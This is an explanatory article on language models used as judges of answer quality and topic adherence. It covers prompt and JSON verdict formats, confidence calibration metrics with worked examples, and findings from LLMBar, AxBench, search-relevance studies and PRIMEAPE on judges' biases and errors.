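# Strong language models as judges of quality and topic adherence: criteria, JSON verdicts and stated confidence

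## What a judge model is asked and what it returns

A judge is a language model used to evaluate text, usually text that other language models wrote. It receives the text with instructions and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no. This practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is the prompt around it, P is the model's probability function and E is the resulting evaluation. The verdict is generated text like any other, and it depends on the wording of C as well as on x.

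The prompt normally names one or more criteria, which are the properties the judge is to assess. A written list of criteria is a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics yield a single overall judgment, analytic rubrics score each dimension separately, and atomic rubrics divide quality into yes-or-no propositions. The typical holistic criterion is overall quality, or how good a text is, all things considered. Topic adherence, which many studies call relevance, is narrower. A text adheres to its topic if it addresses the request behind it, however good or bad the writing.

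### From human raters to judges

Before 2023, researchers mainly evaluated open-ended answers with automatic metrics or human raters. Metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, but an open-ended answer often has no single reference. Human raters could judge such answers, but they were slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters by comparing its choices with about 3,000 expert votes and about 3,000 crowdsourced votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In the same year, Liang, Hashimoto and colleagues at Stanford reported that the prompts in AlpacaFarm, their simulator of human feedback, cost 45 times less than crowd-workers.

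In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe judge models as the default way to evaluate open-ended model behaviour. They measured a cost of about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 at a low reasoning setting, with a median wait of 1.89 seconds. This cost recurs with every new model version and every new batch of answers.

Researchers on text generation adopted judge models quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) extracted the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation at four conferences. Under 1% of the papers used a judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. From 2020 to 2025, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper drop among papers on long-form text at the ACL conference. By its automated count, 192 of 289 papers used human evaluation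 in 2023 (66%), compared with 351 of 806 in 2025 (44%).

A regression by Yang and colleagues suggests that judge models are not simply replacing human evaluation. After adjustment for year, task and venue, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one. Some of the human effort has evidently moved from rating the text to checking the judge, though only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge with human ratings. Where Yang and colleagues could extract the comparison, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. A judge that does well on overall quality may therefore still do badly on a specific criterion.

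### Two answers side by side, or one at a time

Suppose a user asks for a short essay on the causes of the 1929 stock market crash. Answer A is polished and well organised, but it discusses the 2008 crash. Answer B is plain and a bit clumsy, but it discusses the 1929 crash.

A developer can ask a judge to compare these essays in two ways. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains both essays and the judge picks the better one. In pointwise judging, each prompt contains one essay, the judge returns a score, and the developer compares the two scores. Gu and colleagues list pairwise formats with two options (A or B), three options (A, B or a tie), and four options, which split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". A format in which the judge must pick one of the listed options is a forced choice, whether or not a tie is one of them.

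According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while pointwise scoring suits jobs that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution. Zheng and colleagues write that a single score can miss a subtle difference between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes. However, comparing every pair among twenty systems takes 190 judgments per question, while pointwise scoring takes twenty.

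Pairwise judging also has failure modes that pointwise judging cannot have. One is sensitivity to the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the positions. GPT-4 returned the same result both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Their remedy was to count a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise to record a tie. Those models are old and the pairs were deliberately hard. Li and colleagues found that JEV, a cheap service that returns label probabilities and no text, reversed its choice after a swap on 95 of 1,850 ordinary benchmark pairs, or about 5%. Another failure is intransitivity, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that this is common, and more so among weaker judges.

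The most direct test of the two methods is in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering and ran the judge again. Across four open models, the pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when the judge scored each answer alone on a scale of 1 to 7. In a second experiment, the researchers verified with a program that both answers followed every formatting instruction, so the correct result was a tie. The pairwise judges returned a tie at most 7.3% of the time, while the pointwise scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases.

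The first result is the stronger evidence. A seven-point scale produces many ties whether or not the answers are equally good, so a high tie rate does not prove that the judges can tell. Two of the four models were also very small, and none is a current frontier model. Still, the flips are directly relevant to the 1929 pair, because Answer A has the sort of surface appeal that changed those judges' verdicts, and a pairwise prompt places it right next to the plainer Answer B.

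### A prompt and the object it returns

A pairwise prompt for the two essays could read as follows, with the essays pasted in below it:

```
Request: "Write a short essay on the causes of the 1929
stock market crash."

Compare answers A and B on two criteria.

topic_adherence: Which answer does more to address the
request as written? Ignore style, polish and length.

overall_quality: Which answer would serve the person who
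made the request better, all things considered?

For each criterion return "A", "B" or "tie". Return "tie"
only if you cannot separate the answers on that criterion.
Also return your confidence, from 0 to 1.
Return a JSON object and nothing else.
```

JSON is a plain-text format of named fields that a program can read directly. A judge might return this:

```
{
  "topic_adherence": "B",
  "overall_quality": "A",
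  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

The first verdict is right. The second is hard to defend, since an essay on the wrong crash is of little use to someone who wanted one on 1929, but polished writing makes this kind of mistake more likely. The order of the fields may also matter, because a model writes them one after another. The last field is the judge's stated confidence, a number it writes when prompted for one.

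The JSON object doesn't show what the 0.9 refers to. It could be the judge's confidence in the topic verdict, which is easy because the essay is either about 2008 or not, or in the quality verdict, which involves a trade-off. It could also be the chance that both verdicts are right, or a loose average of these quantities. If the judge's separate confidences were 0.97 for topic and 0.6 for quality, the chance of both being right would be between 0.57 and 0.60, however the two errors are related. The ambiguity comes from the prompt, which requested two verdicts but only one confidence score.

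Published prompts have versions of the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a pairwise prompt that names relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, and asks for a single choice of A, B or TIE and one confidence rating from 1 to 5. The prompt sets no weights for these criteria, although on the 1929 pair relevance favours B and clarity probably favours A. The confidence rating does apply to only one verdict, as it does in the JSON template of *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which has fields for the selected output, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. The judge in *Asking Back* (2026) returns a verdict, a confidence, the evidence and a reason. The study logs the confidence but leaves it out of every reported figure, on the grounds that stated confidence correlates only weakly with correctness.

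A judge is likely to be more certain about some criteria than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* that checks on format are typically clear-cut, while tone and helpfulness are subjective. In their example, an anxious user wants help with a job interview, and the judge wrongly credits a curt reply with an empathetic tone. Because of that one doubtful verdict, the curt reply is judged to meet four of the five criteria and a warm reply only three, although humans prefer the warm one. To address this, they put each criterion to the judge in six paraphrases and give it less weight when the answers disagree, so the judge doesn't need to state its confidence.

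The usefulness of a confidence signal also depends on the criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined JEV's label probabilities separately for each criterion. Higher confidence was associated with correct verdicts on one correctness criterion, but with wrong verdicts on five others, including factuality and phraseology. Those criteria were selected after the results were known, so the pattern needs a new test.

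A developer can avoid the ambiguity by requesting a separate confidence for each verdict, or by judging each criterion in a separate call, as the software framework *Autorubric* (2026) does. The framework uses separate calls to counter "criterion conflation", which its documentation lists among the known failures of LLM-based evaluation.

### Checking the verdicts

Checking a verdict requires a reference label, which can be a human preference, an expert's mark, or a known correct answer. References have weaknesses too. Mei and colleagues found that only around half of the papers they analysed reported the guidelines their human raters used, or justified the dimensions they rated. If the raters of the 1929 pair had no definition of quality, a label of "A" might mean only that A reads better.

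Take fifteen invented verdicts on a single criterion, ten for A at confidence 0.9 and five for B at 0.6:

| Judge's verdict | Confidence | Reference: A | Reference: B | Reference: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 verdicts) | 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B (5 verdicts) | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| tie (0 verdicts) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference, here 10 of 15, or 0.667. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. A judge that assigned ten A's and five B's at random would match these references 46.7% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over that rate divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.667 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 0.375.

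Accuracy also doesn't show that this judge missed both ties. Macro-F1 does, because it is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that were right, recall is the share of the true cases it caught, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Label A has precision 0.7 and recall 0.875, so its F1 is 0.778. Label B scores 0.6 on all three measures, and the tie label has an F1 of 0. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.459.

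Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. Li and colleagues used macro-F1 on a set of 150 replies, of which 99 were correct, 25 were incorrect and 26 had no answer. A judge that returned "correct" every time would reach 66% accuracy on that set but a macro-F1 of 0.27.

### Checking the confidence

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy: verdicts at 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took up as its main metric and which most later work has copied. The calculation sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

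ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The judge states a confidence of 0.9 for ten of the fifteen verdicts, and seven of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. It states 0.6 for the other five, and three are right, so the gap is zero. ECE is therefore (10/15) × 0.2 + (5/15) × 0 = 0.133. In this sample the judge is overconfident at 0.9 and well calibrated at 0.6, but fifteen verdicts are far too few to be sure of that. A perfectly calibrated judge would get seven or fewer right out of ten at 0.9 about 7% of the time.

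The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right verdict and 0.81 for a wrong one; at 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. Over the fifteen verdicts, these add up to 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.70, and dividing by 15 gives a score of about 0.247.

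The ambiguity in the 1929 object also affects its Brier score. The penalty is 0.01 if the 0.9 belongs to the topic verdict, but 0.81 if it belongs to the quality verdict and the reference there is B.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for pure guessing. Ten right verdicts and five wrong ones make 50 possible pairs. In 14 of them the right verdict has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, so the bet wins. In 9 the confidences are reversed, so it loses. The remaining 27 are ties and count half each. The AUROC is therefore (14 + 13.5) / 50 = 0.55, barely better than guessing.

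Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and a judge can have either without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one half of the proof: attach the overall accuracy to every answer as its confidence, and ECE is zero although right and wrong answers look identical. For the other half, imagine a judge that writes 0.95 whenever it is right and 0.85 whenever it is wrong. Here are both next to the original, with the same ten right and five wrong verdicts each time:

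| Confidence on the fifteen verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 on ten, 0.6 on five | 0.133 | 0.247 | 0.55 |
| 0.667 on every verdict | 0 | 0.222 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.85 if wrong | 0.317 | 0.243 | 1.00 |

The middle judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. About 100 of every 300 verdicts would be wrong, and the scores wouldn't show which. The last judge has the worst calibration of the three, yet a cutoff at 0.9 separates all its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Its fault is also easier to repair, because a batch of labelled examples would show how often its verdicts at 0.95 and 0.85 are correct, whereas no relabelling could separate the middle judge's fifteen identical scores.

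The judge that cannot rank gets the best Brier score, and the score's components explain why. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.222 in all three rows. For the last judge, the calibration penalty adds 0.243 to the score, while resolution, which measures how well the judge sorts right from wrong, subtracts 0.222. The Brier score alone does not show which component is responsible, which is a reason to report all three measures, as Li and colleagues do.

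Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because models often put their stated confidence on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect a ranking measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers this a defect, since a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its AUROC, which makes the measure less useful in deployment. The better choice depends on how the confidence is used. A developer who sends the least certain verdicts to a human reviewer needs ranking and can set the threshold on labelled data, while a reader who takes "90% sure" at face value needs calibration. The answer format can also determine which measures are available. A rating of 4 out of 5, the kind that Landesberg's prompt elicits, is not a probability, so ECE and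 the Brier score are undefined until someone converts the ratings to probabilities, whereas AUROC needs only their order.

A judge model's confidence may not distinguish its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare pairs of search passages for relevance, the nearest equivalent to topic adherence in web search, and found that their average confidence was nearly the same for correct and incorrect choices.

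## Polished answers to the wrong request: LLMBar and AxBench

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs of answers that presents judges with problems like the invented essay on the wrong crash. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction. The other often has the better tone, format or level of detail, so a judge with only a general notion of "better" may well choose it.

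Instruction following is broader than topic adherence. It means reading an open-ended request correctly and meeting its requirements, which can include length or format, so an answer can stay on topic and still fail. However, the largest group of LLMBar pairs tests the same failure as the 1929 pair, where a good answer addresses a different request from the one given.

### How the pairs were built

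LLMBar's reference labels should not depend on taste, so Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs from older datasets in which neither answer was objectively better. One discarded instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and the two answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?". The old dataset recorded a human preference for the first. To check the remaining labels, pairs of authors who had not built the set judged 80 sampled items and agreed with each other on 94%. The corresponding agreement rate for AlpacaFarm was 66%.

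A hundred of the pairs form the Natural set, which comes from existing preference data. The other 319 are adversarial and fall into four subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the worse answer | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset | 64.2% | 78.7% |
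| GPTInst | 92 | A good answer to a near-miss instruction that GPT-4 wrote | 76.6% | 86.4% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, prompted for a plausible but unhelpful answer | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers | 75.0% | 80.4% |

The Neighbor subset comes closest to testing topic adherence. For each instruction, the researchers searched the same dataset for the most similar other instruction, measured by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). They capped the similarity so that the two instructions would need different answers. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, then answered the original instruction. For the neighbouring instruction, they used the dataset's existing answer, written by a stronger model or a person. The two answers form a pair, and both are presented as replies to the original instruction.

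One instruction, for example, is to find the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4. The similar instruction paired with it is a general question about how to calculate a cube's surface area. The correct output for the first instruction is "96", and the competing output is a short explanation that ends in the formula 6s². The explanation looks more helpful but never gives the number. LLaMA-7B originally answered "144", which the researchers corrected by hand.

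GPTInst works the same way, but GPT-4 wrote the second instruction, usually by swapping a phrase. For example, it changed a question about the meaning of "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry". In the Manual subset, one instruction is a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum, and the worse one is a long paragraph on Catalan culture and politics that doesn't mention the referendum.

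To keep the hardest candidates, the researchers then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders, dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the rest by hand. Because of this filter, accuracy on the adversarial subsets does not estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary work, and it is especially unfair to ChatGPT, which the pairs were selected to fool.

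### What stating the rule changed

The plain prompt told the judge to select the better output for the instruction, with no ties allowed. This is close to asking for a verdict on overall quality. A second version added three rules. The main one told the judge to prioritise whether the output "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction", and only then consider helpfulness, accuracy and detail. The other two told it to penalise content the instruction didn't ask for and to avoid bias, including from the order of the answers.

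With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the Natural pairs but only 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs. Adding the rules raised its accuracy by 14.5 percentage points on the Neighbor pairs and by two on the Natural pairs. Only the prompt had changed, so a good part of GPT-4's trouble was that the plain prompt didn't specify how much adherence mattered. Weaker judges gained less on the Neighbor pairs. Google's PaLM2 rose from 51% to 63%, and ChatGPT rose from 18% to 19%.

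Accuracy hides one important detail. Zeng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and also reported how often the two verdicts agreed. From those two rates one can recover how many of the 134 Neighbor pairs each judge got right both times, got wrong both times, or decided differently after the swap. The same arithmetic works for their pointwise test, which used a scale of 0 to 9 and counted equal scores as half right:

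| Judge and method | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, pairwise, plain prompt | 6 | 36 | 92 |
| GPT-4, pairwise, plain prompt | 79 | 14 | 41 |
| GPT-4, pairwise, with rules | 101 | 9 | 24 |
| GPT-4, pointwise, plain prompt | 64 | 43 | 27 |
| GPT-4, pointwise, with rules | 90 | 29 | 15 |

GPT-4 with the plain prompt chose the answer to the wrong request in both orders on 41 pairs. Swapping the order cannot reveal these errors. It reveals only the 14 undecided pairs, where the verdict changed with the order. Having GPT-4 reconcile its two verdicts after a swap made it consistent on 99% of LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, but its accuracy was the same as with the rules alone.

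Pointwise scoring was about as accurate as the plain prompt (63.8% against 64.2%), but GPT-4 made fewer outright mistakes and returned many more equal scores. This fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that pairwise prompts make judges more susceptible to surface appeal. Even when GPT-4 saw each answer alone, however, it still gave the off-request answer the higher score on 27 pairs.

Two additions helped further. In one, GPT-4 first wrote up to three questions specific to the instruction, in effect a small rubric. In the other, it first answered the instruction and then used that answer as a reference. With the rules and both additions, accuracy on the Neighbor pairs reached 85.4%. Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 with rules from 80.8% to 76.6% across the adversarial subsets. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations were often biased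 even more towards the superficially better answer.

Models trained to predict preferences did worse than GPT-4. AlpacaFarm's developers had used human preferences to train a reward model, which scores answers during another model's training. It was right on 70% of the Natural pairs and 38% of the Neighbor pairs. Its training data recorded only which answer people preferred overall, and so didn't distinguish good writing from doing what the user asked.

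In an additional test, the researchers attached a wording constraint to each instruction and stated that meeting it mattered more than quality. Even with the rules, GPT-4 picked the compliant answer 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. A simple program is a better tool for checking constraints like these.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

These figures come from the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which are long out of date. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), an audit, ran LLMBar on eight newer judges: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Qwen3-4B reached 61.7% and Qwen3-32B 67.8%. GLM-5.1, a reference judge outside the main eight, scored highest at 90.0%.

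Zeng and colleagues gave the five subsets equal weight in their averages, so their 2023 results have to be reweighted by subset size to compare them with these. After reweighting, GPT-4 was right on about 76% of all pairs with the plain prompt, 84% with the rules, and 87% with the rules, questions and reference answer together. GLM-5.1 is well ahead of GPT-4 with the plain prompt but only slightly ahead of GPT-4 with its best prompt. The prompts differ between the studies, so small gaps mean little. None of the audited judges is a current frontier model, so 90% is a lower bound on what judges can now do.

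How well a model judges does not depend on size alone. *VERA* (2026) trains small models as judges. On the adversarial subsets, its 8-billion-parameter model scores 65% and its 14-billion-parameter model 70%, compared with an average of 73% for plain GPT-4.

In the audit by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict after an order swap on 32.0% of the pairs, while the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so one of the two verdicts in each flip must be wrong, whereas on ordinary data a flip may only mean that the two answers are about equally good. A judge that flips on 14.7% of pairs can't average more than 92.7% accuracy over the two orders. The audit also measured verbosity bias by padding with a fixed, harmless string. This bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

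The more accurate of the eight judges flipped less often (a correlation of −0.957), but all eight showed some bias. The most recent MiniMax release had the 14.7% flip rate, so a newer version is not necessarily a more consistent judge.

Repeating the question does little to correct these errors. A majority vote over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B was right on 48.2% of the pairs, compared with 46.3% for one run, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The audit estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated runs at 0.94 or more for the Qwen3 judges and around 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Five matching verdicts from the same judge are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent verdicts.

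### Three scores and a harmonic mean

The LLMBar rules set which property comes first, but the judge must still combine everything into one verdict. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each property separately and combines the scores by formula. It compares methods of steering, or making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers, for instance by altering its internal activations. A steered model might have to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments. It can fail by leaving out the concept, ignoring the question, or producing gibberish.

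The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives three separate prompts and returns a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each:

- The concept score measures how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- The instruct score measures whether the answer is related to the instruction.
- The fluency score measures how natural the text reads.

The instruct prompt nearly defines topic adherence, because it restricts the judge to relatedness "in terms of topic, regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". All three prompts require a short explanation before the score, which Wu and colleagues found much better than requesting the score alone. The LLMBar result was the opposite, but the tasks are too different to compare directly because the judge here explains one narrow property, while on LLMBar it had to explain an overall preference.

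Wu and colleagues had also tried a single prompt that covered both the instruction and the concept. It didn't work because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction, though they give no figures for this. Separate criteria are meant to prevent success on one property from concealing failure on another.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

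H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

If any score is 0, H is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 therefore gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. The difference between the formulas is clearest for two answers with the same ordinary average:

| Scores | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
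| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

In one of AxBench's published examples, the steered model answered the question about natural selection by writing that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praising its attendees. The judge gave it the scores in the third row, with 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. This odd but recognisable attempt has a higher harmonic mean than a fluent answer that omits one of the requirements altogether.

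The formula treats every criterion as necessary, so fluency cannot make up for answering the wrong question. That is reasonable for steering and for most uses of topic adherence, but it is too harsh when a criterion is only desirable. For example, rough notes for a colleague may be useful even with a fluency score of 0. The formula also weights the criteria equally and counts a 2 as worth twice a 1, although the judge is choosing among three verbal descriptions.

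It also assumes that the zeros are correct. If a judge wrongly gives a 0 5% of the time, independently for each of the three criteria, a perfect answer has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of an overall score of 0. Under the ordinary average, one mistaken zero would only reduce the score from 2 to 1.33.

AxBench contains an example whose component scores look wrong. Under a heading about fluent but irrelevant responses, Wu and colleagues print a passage about picnics, laughter and music, again as an answer to the question about natural selection. The passage is full of the required positive sentiment but has nothing to do with evolution. The printed scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, the reverse of what one would expect. They match the preceding example's scores, so this may be a printing error. The overall score is 0 either way, so a reader who saw only that score would not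 notice the problem.

A low average also doesn't show which criterion failed. Sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's activations into separate features, averaged 0.165 as a steering method, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, so at least 83% of the answers steered with sparse autoencoders must have received a 0 on at least one criterion. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result by showing that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark when they used supervised data to select and label the features. The harmonic mean was correct that the original answers failed, but the separate scores and further experiments were needed to find out why.

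For the 1929 pair, the harmonic mean offers less protection than it seems to. AxBench's instruct scale gives 0 only to text unrelated to the instruction and 1 to text that is minimally or indirectly relevant, so an essay on the 2008 crash could easily get a 1. If the judge scores only topic and writing, polished Answer A might get 1 for topic and 2 for writing, while clumsy Answer B gets 2 and 1. Both would then have a harmonic mean of 1.33. The LLMBar cube example is harder still, because the general formula is closely related to the question and might get a 2 for topic.

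So the harmonic mean penalizes an answer that is entirely off topic, but when an answer is only partly off topic, it gives topic no more weight than writing quality. A developer who wants topic to take priority needs a stricter definition of topic adherence, such as whether the text answers the specific request, and could then compare quality only among the answers that pass.

### When the right words are enough

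A separate topic score also depends on the judge's ability to recognise relevance. Research on search engines tests this ability directly, because relevance is the judge's only criterion there. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) had nine models rate 4,222 passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) for the query that had retrieved them. It compared the ratings with those of human assessors, counting 2 and 3 as relevant.

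The human assessors found 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 found 53% relevant, Claude 3 Opus 61% and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. GPT-4o was the exception among the stronger models, at 32%. Rating too many passages as relevant made positive verdicts much less reliable than negative ones. The assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's "not relevant" verdicts but only 56% of its "relevant" ones.

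Alaofi and colleagues noticed that many wrongly accepted passages contained the words of the query without answering it. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers generated passages of 100 random words, one for each of 53 queries, and inserted the query at a random position. Every passage should have been rated 0. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them, or roughly 14 of the 53, as perfectly relevant. The sample is small, but even one such rating for random text is a serious error.

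Real but irrelevant passages fooled the judges more often, though usually less badly. With the query inserted, GPT-4 mostly gave them a 1. This is the more realistic test. A passage on a neighbouring subject that repeats the user's words poses the same problem for a search judge as the Neighbor answers do for an LLMBar judge.

The prompt mattered here too. Requiring GPT-4 to explain its rating cut the share of passages it accepted from 53% to 31% and raised the precision of its positive verdicts from 56% to 68%. It also made GPT-4 less easily fooled by the random passages. The basic prompt agreed well with the assessors overall but did badly on the tests with inserted words, so overall agreement was a poor guide to this weakness. A developer who checks a topic criterion only on typical answers could miss the problem. Including some off-topic answers that reuse the request's vocabulary would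 help reveal it.

Later work suggests that stronger judges largely avoid the crudest version of the error. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, added queries or their keywords to unrelated and scrambled passages, and GPT-4o rated at most 1% of them as highly or perfectly relevant. But Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, found that inserted query phrases still led two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, to overrate passages more often.

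Tamber and Lin found a different weakness in GPT-4o. When they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage, it still rated the passage 2 or 3 almost every time, and 3 in about half of the cases. A 2 is defensible because the scale allows for an answer hidden among extraneous material, but a 3 is not, because it requires a passage dedicated to the query. Similarly, if Answer B explained the 1929 crash and then spent two paragraphs on 2008, a judge asked only whether the essay addresses the request would have to decide whether the digression counts against it.

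## Relevance and overall quality judged separately: PRIMEAPE and an essay-marking audit

Testing whether a judge separates relevance from overall quality requires human labels for both on the same pairs of answers. LLMBar has one label per pair, and the search experiments covered only relevance. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected separate labels for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then ran twelve judges on the same pairs.

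### The pairs and their labels

The English part of the dataset has 125 instructions: 100 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, an older test set, and 25 news articles to summarise. The researchers and annotators translated 20 of the requests into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten possible pairs of answers per instruction. For every pair, an annotator chose the better answer or a tie on each criterion and wrote two or three sentences of justification. A second person reviewed each submission. The annotators rejected pairs that contained a refusal or needed specialist knowledge.

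The guidelines define relevance with the question "Which response better follows the instruction and completes the user's request?" Annotators also had to consider whether an answer addressed the entire instruction. This definition is close to LLMBar's instruction following, so it is broader than topic adherence. For overall quality, annotators chose the answer most helpful and satisfactory for the user. The judges got less guidance, as their main prompt defines relevance only as "follows the instruction".

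One request was for the name of actor Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A named *House Party 3*. Answer B named *Friday*, withdrew it, and named *Panther* instead. The annotator marked relevance as a tie, because both answers addressed the question, and preferred A on truthfulness and overall quality. A judge that assesses each criterion separately should do the same, without counting B's factual error against its relevance.

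The annotators recorded a tie on 42.7% of relevance judgments but only 13.8% of overall-quality judgments. So on at least 28.9% of the pairs (42.7 − 13.8), they found the answers equally relevant but still preferred one overall, which a single overall verdict would not show. On only 10.2% of the pairs did the annotator prefer one answer on some criterion and the other answer on a different one. The invented essays on the 1929 crash have this kind of conflict, so a random sample of ordinary answers will contain few pairs like them.

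Tie rates also vary widely by language. For relevance, they range from 4.9% in French and 9.5% in Hindi to 64.9% in Norwegian, although these parts of the dataset share almost all their instructions and the same five answering models. For naturalness, annotators marked ties on 95.1% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. The models may be closer in quality in some languages than in others, but gaps this wide suggest that the annotators also had different thresholds for a tie. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure how often annotators agreed.

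### How closely the judges matched people

With one call covering all five criteria, the five leading judges had these macro-F1 scores, out of 100 and averaged over the languages:

| Judge | Relevance | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 49.8 |
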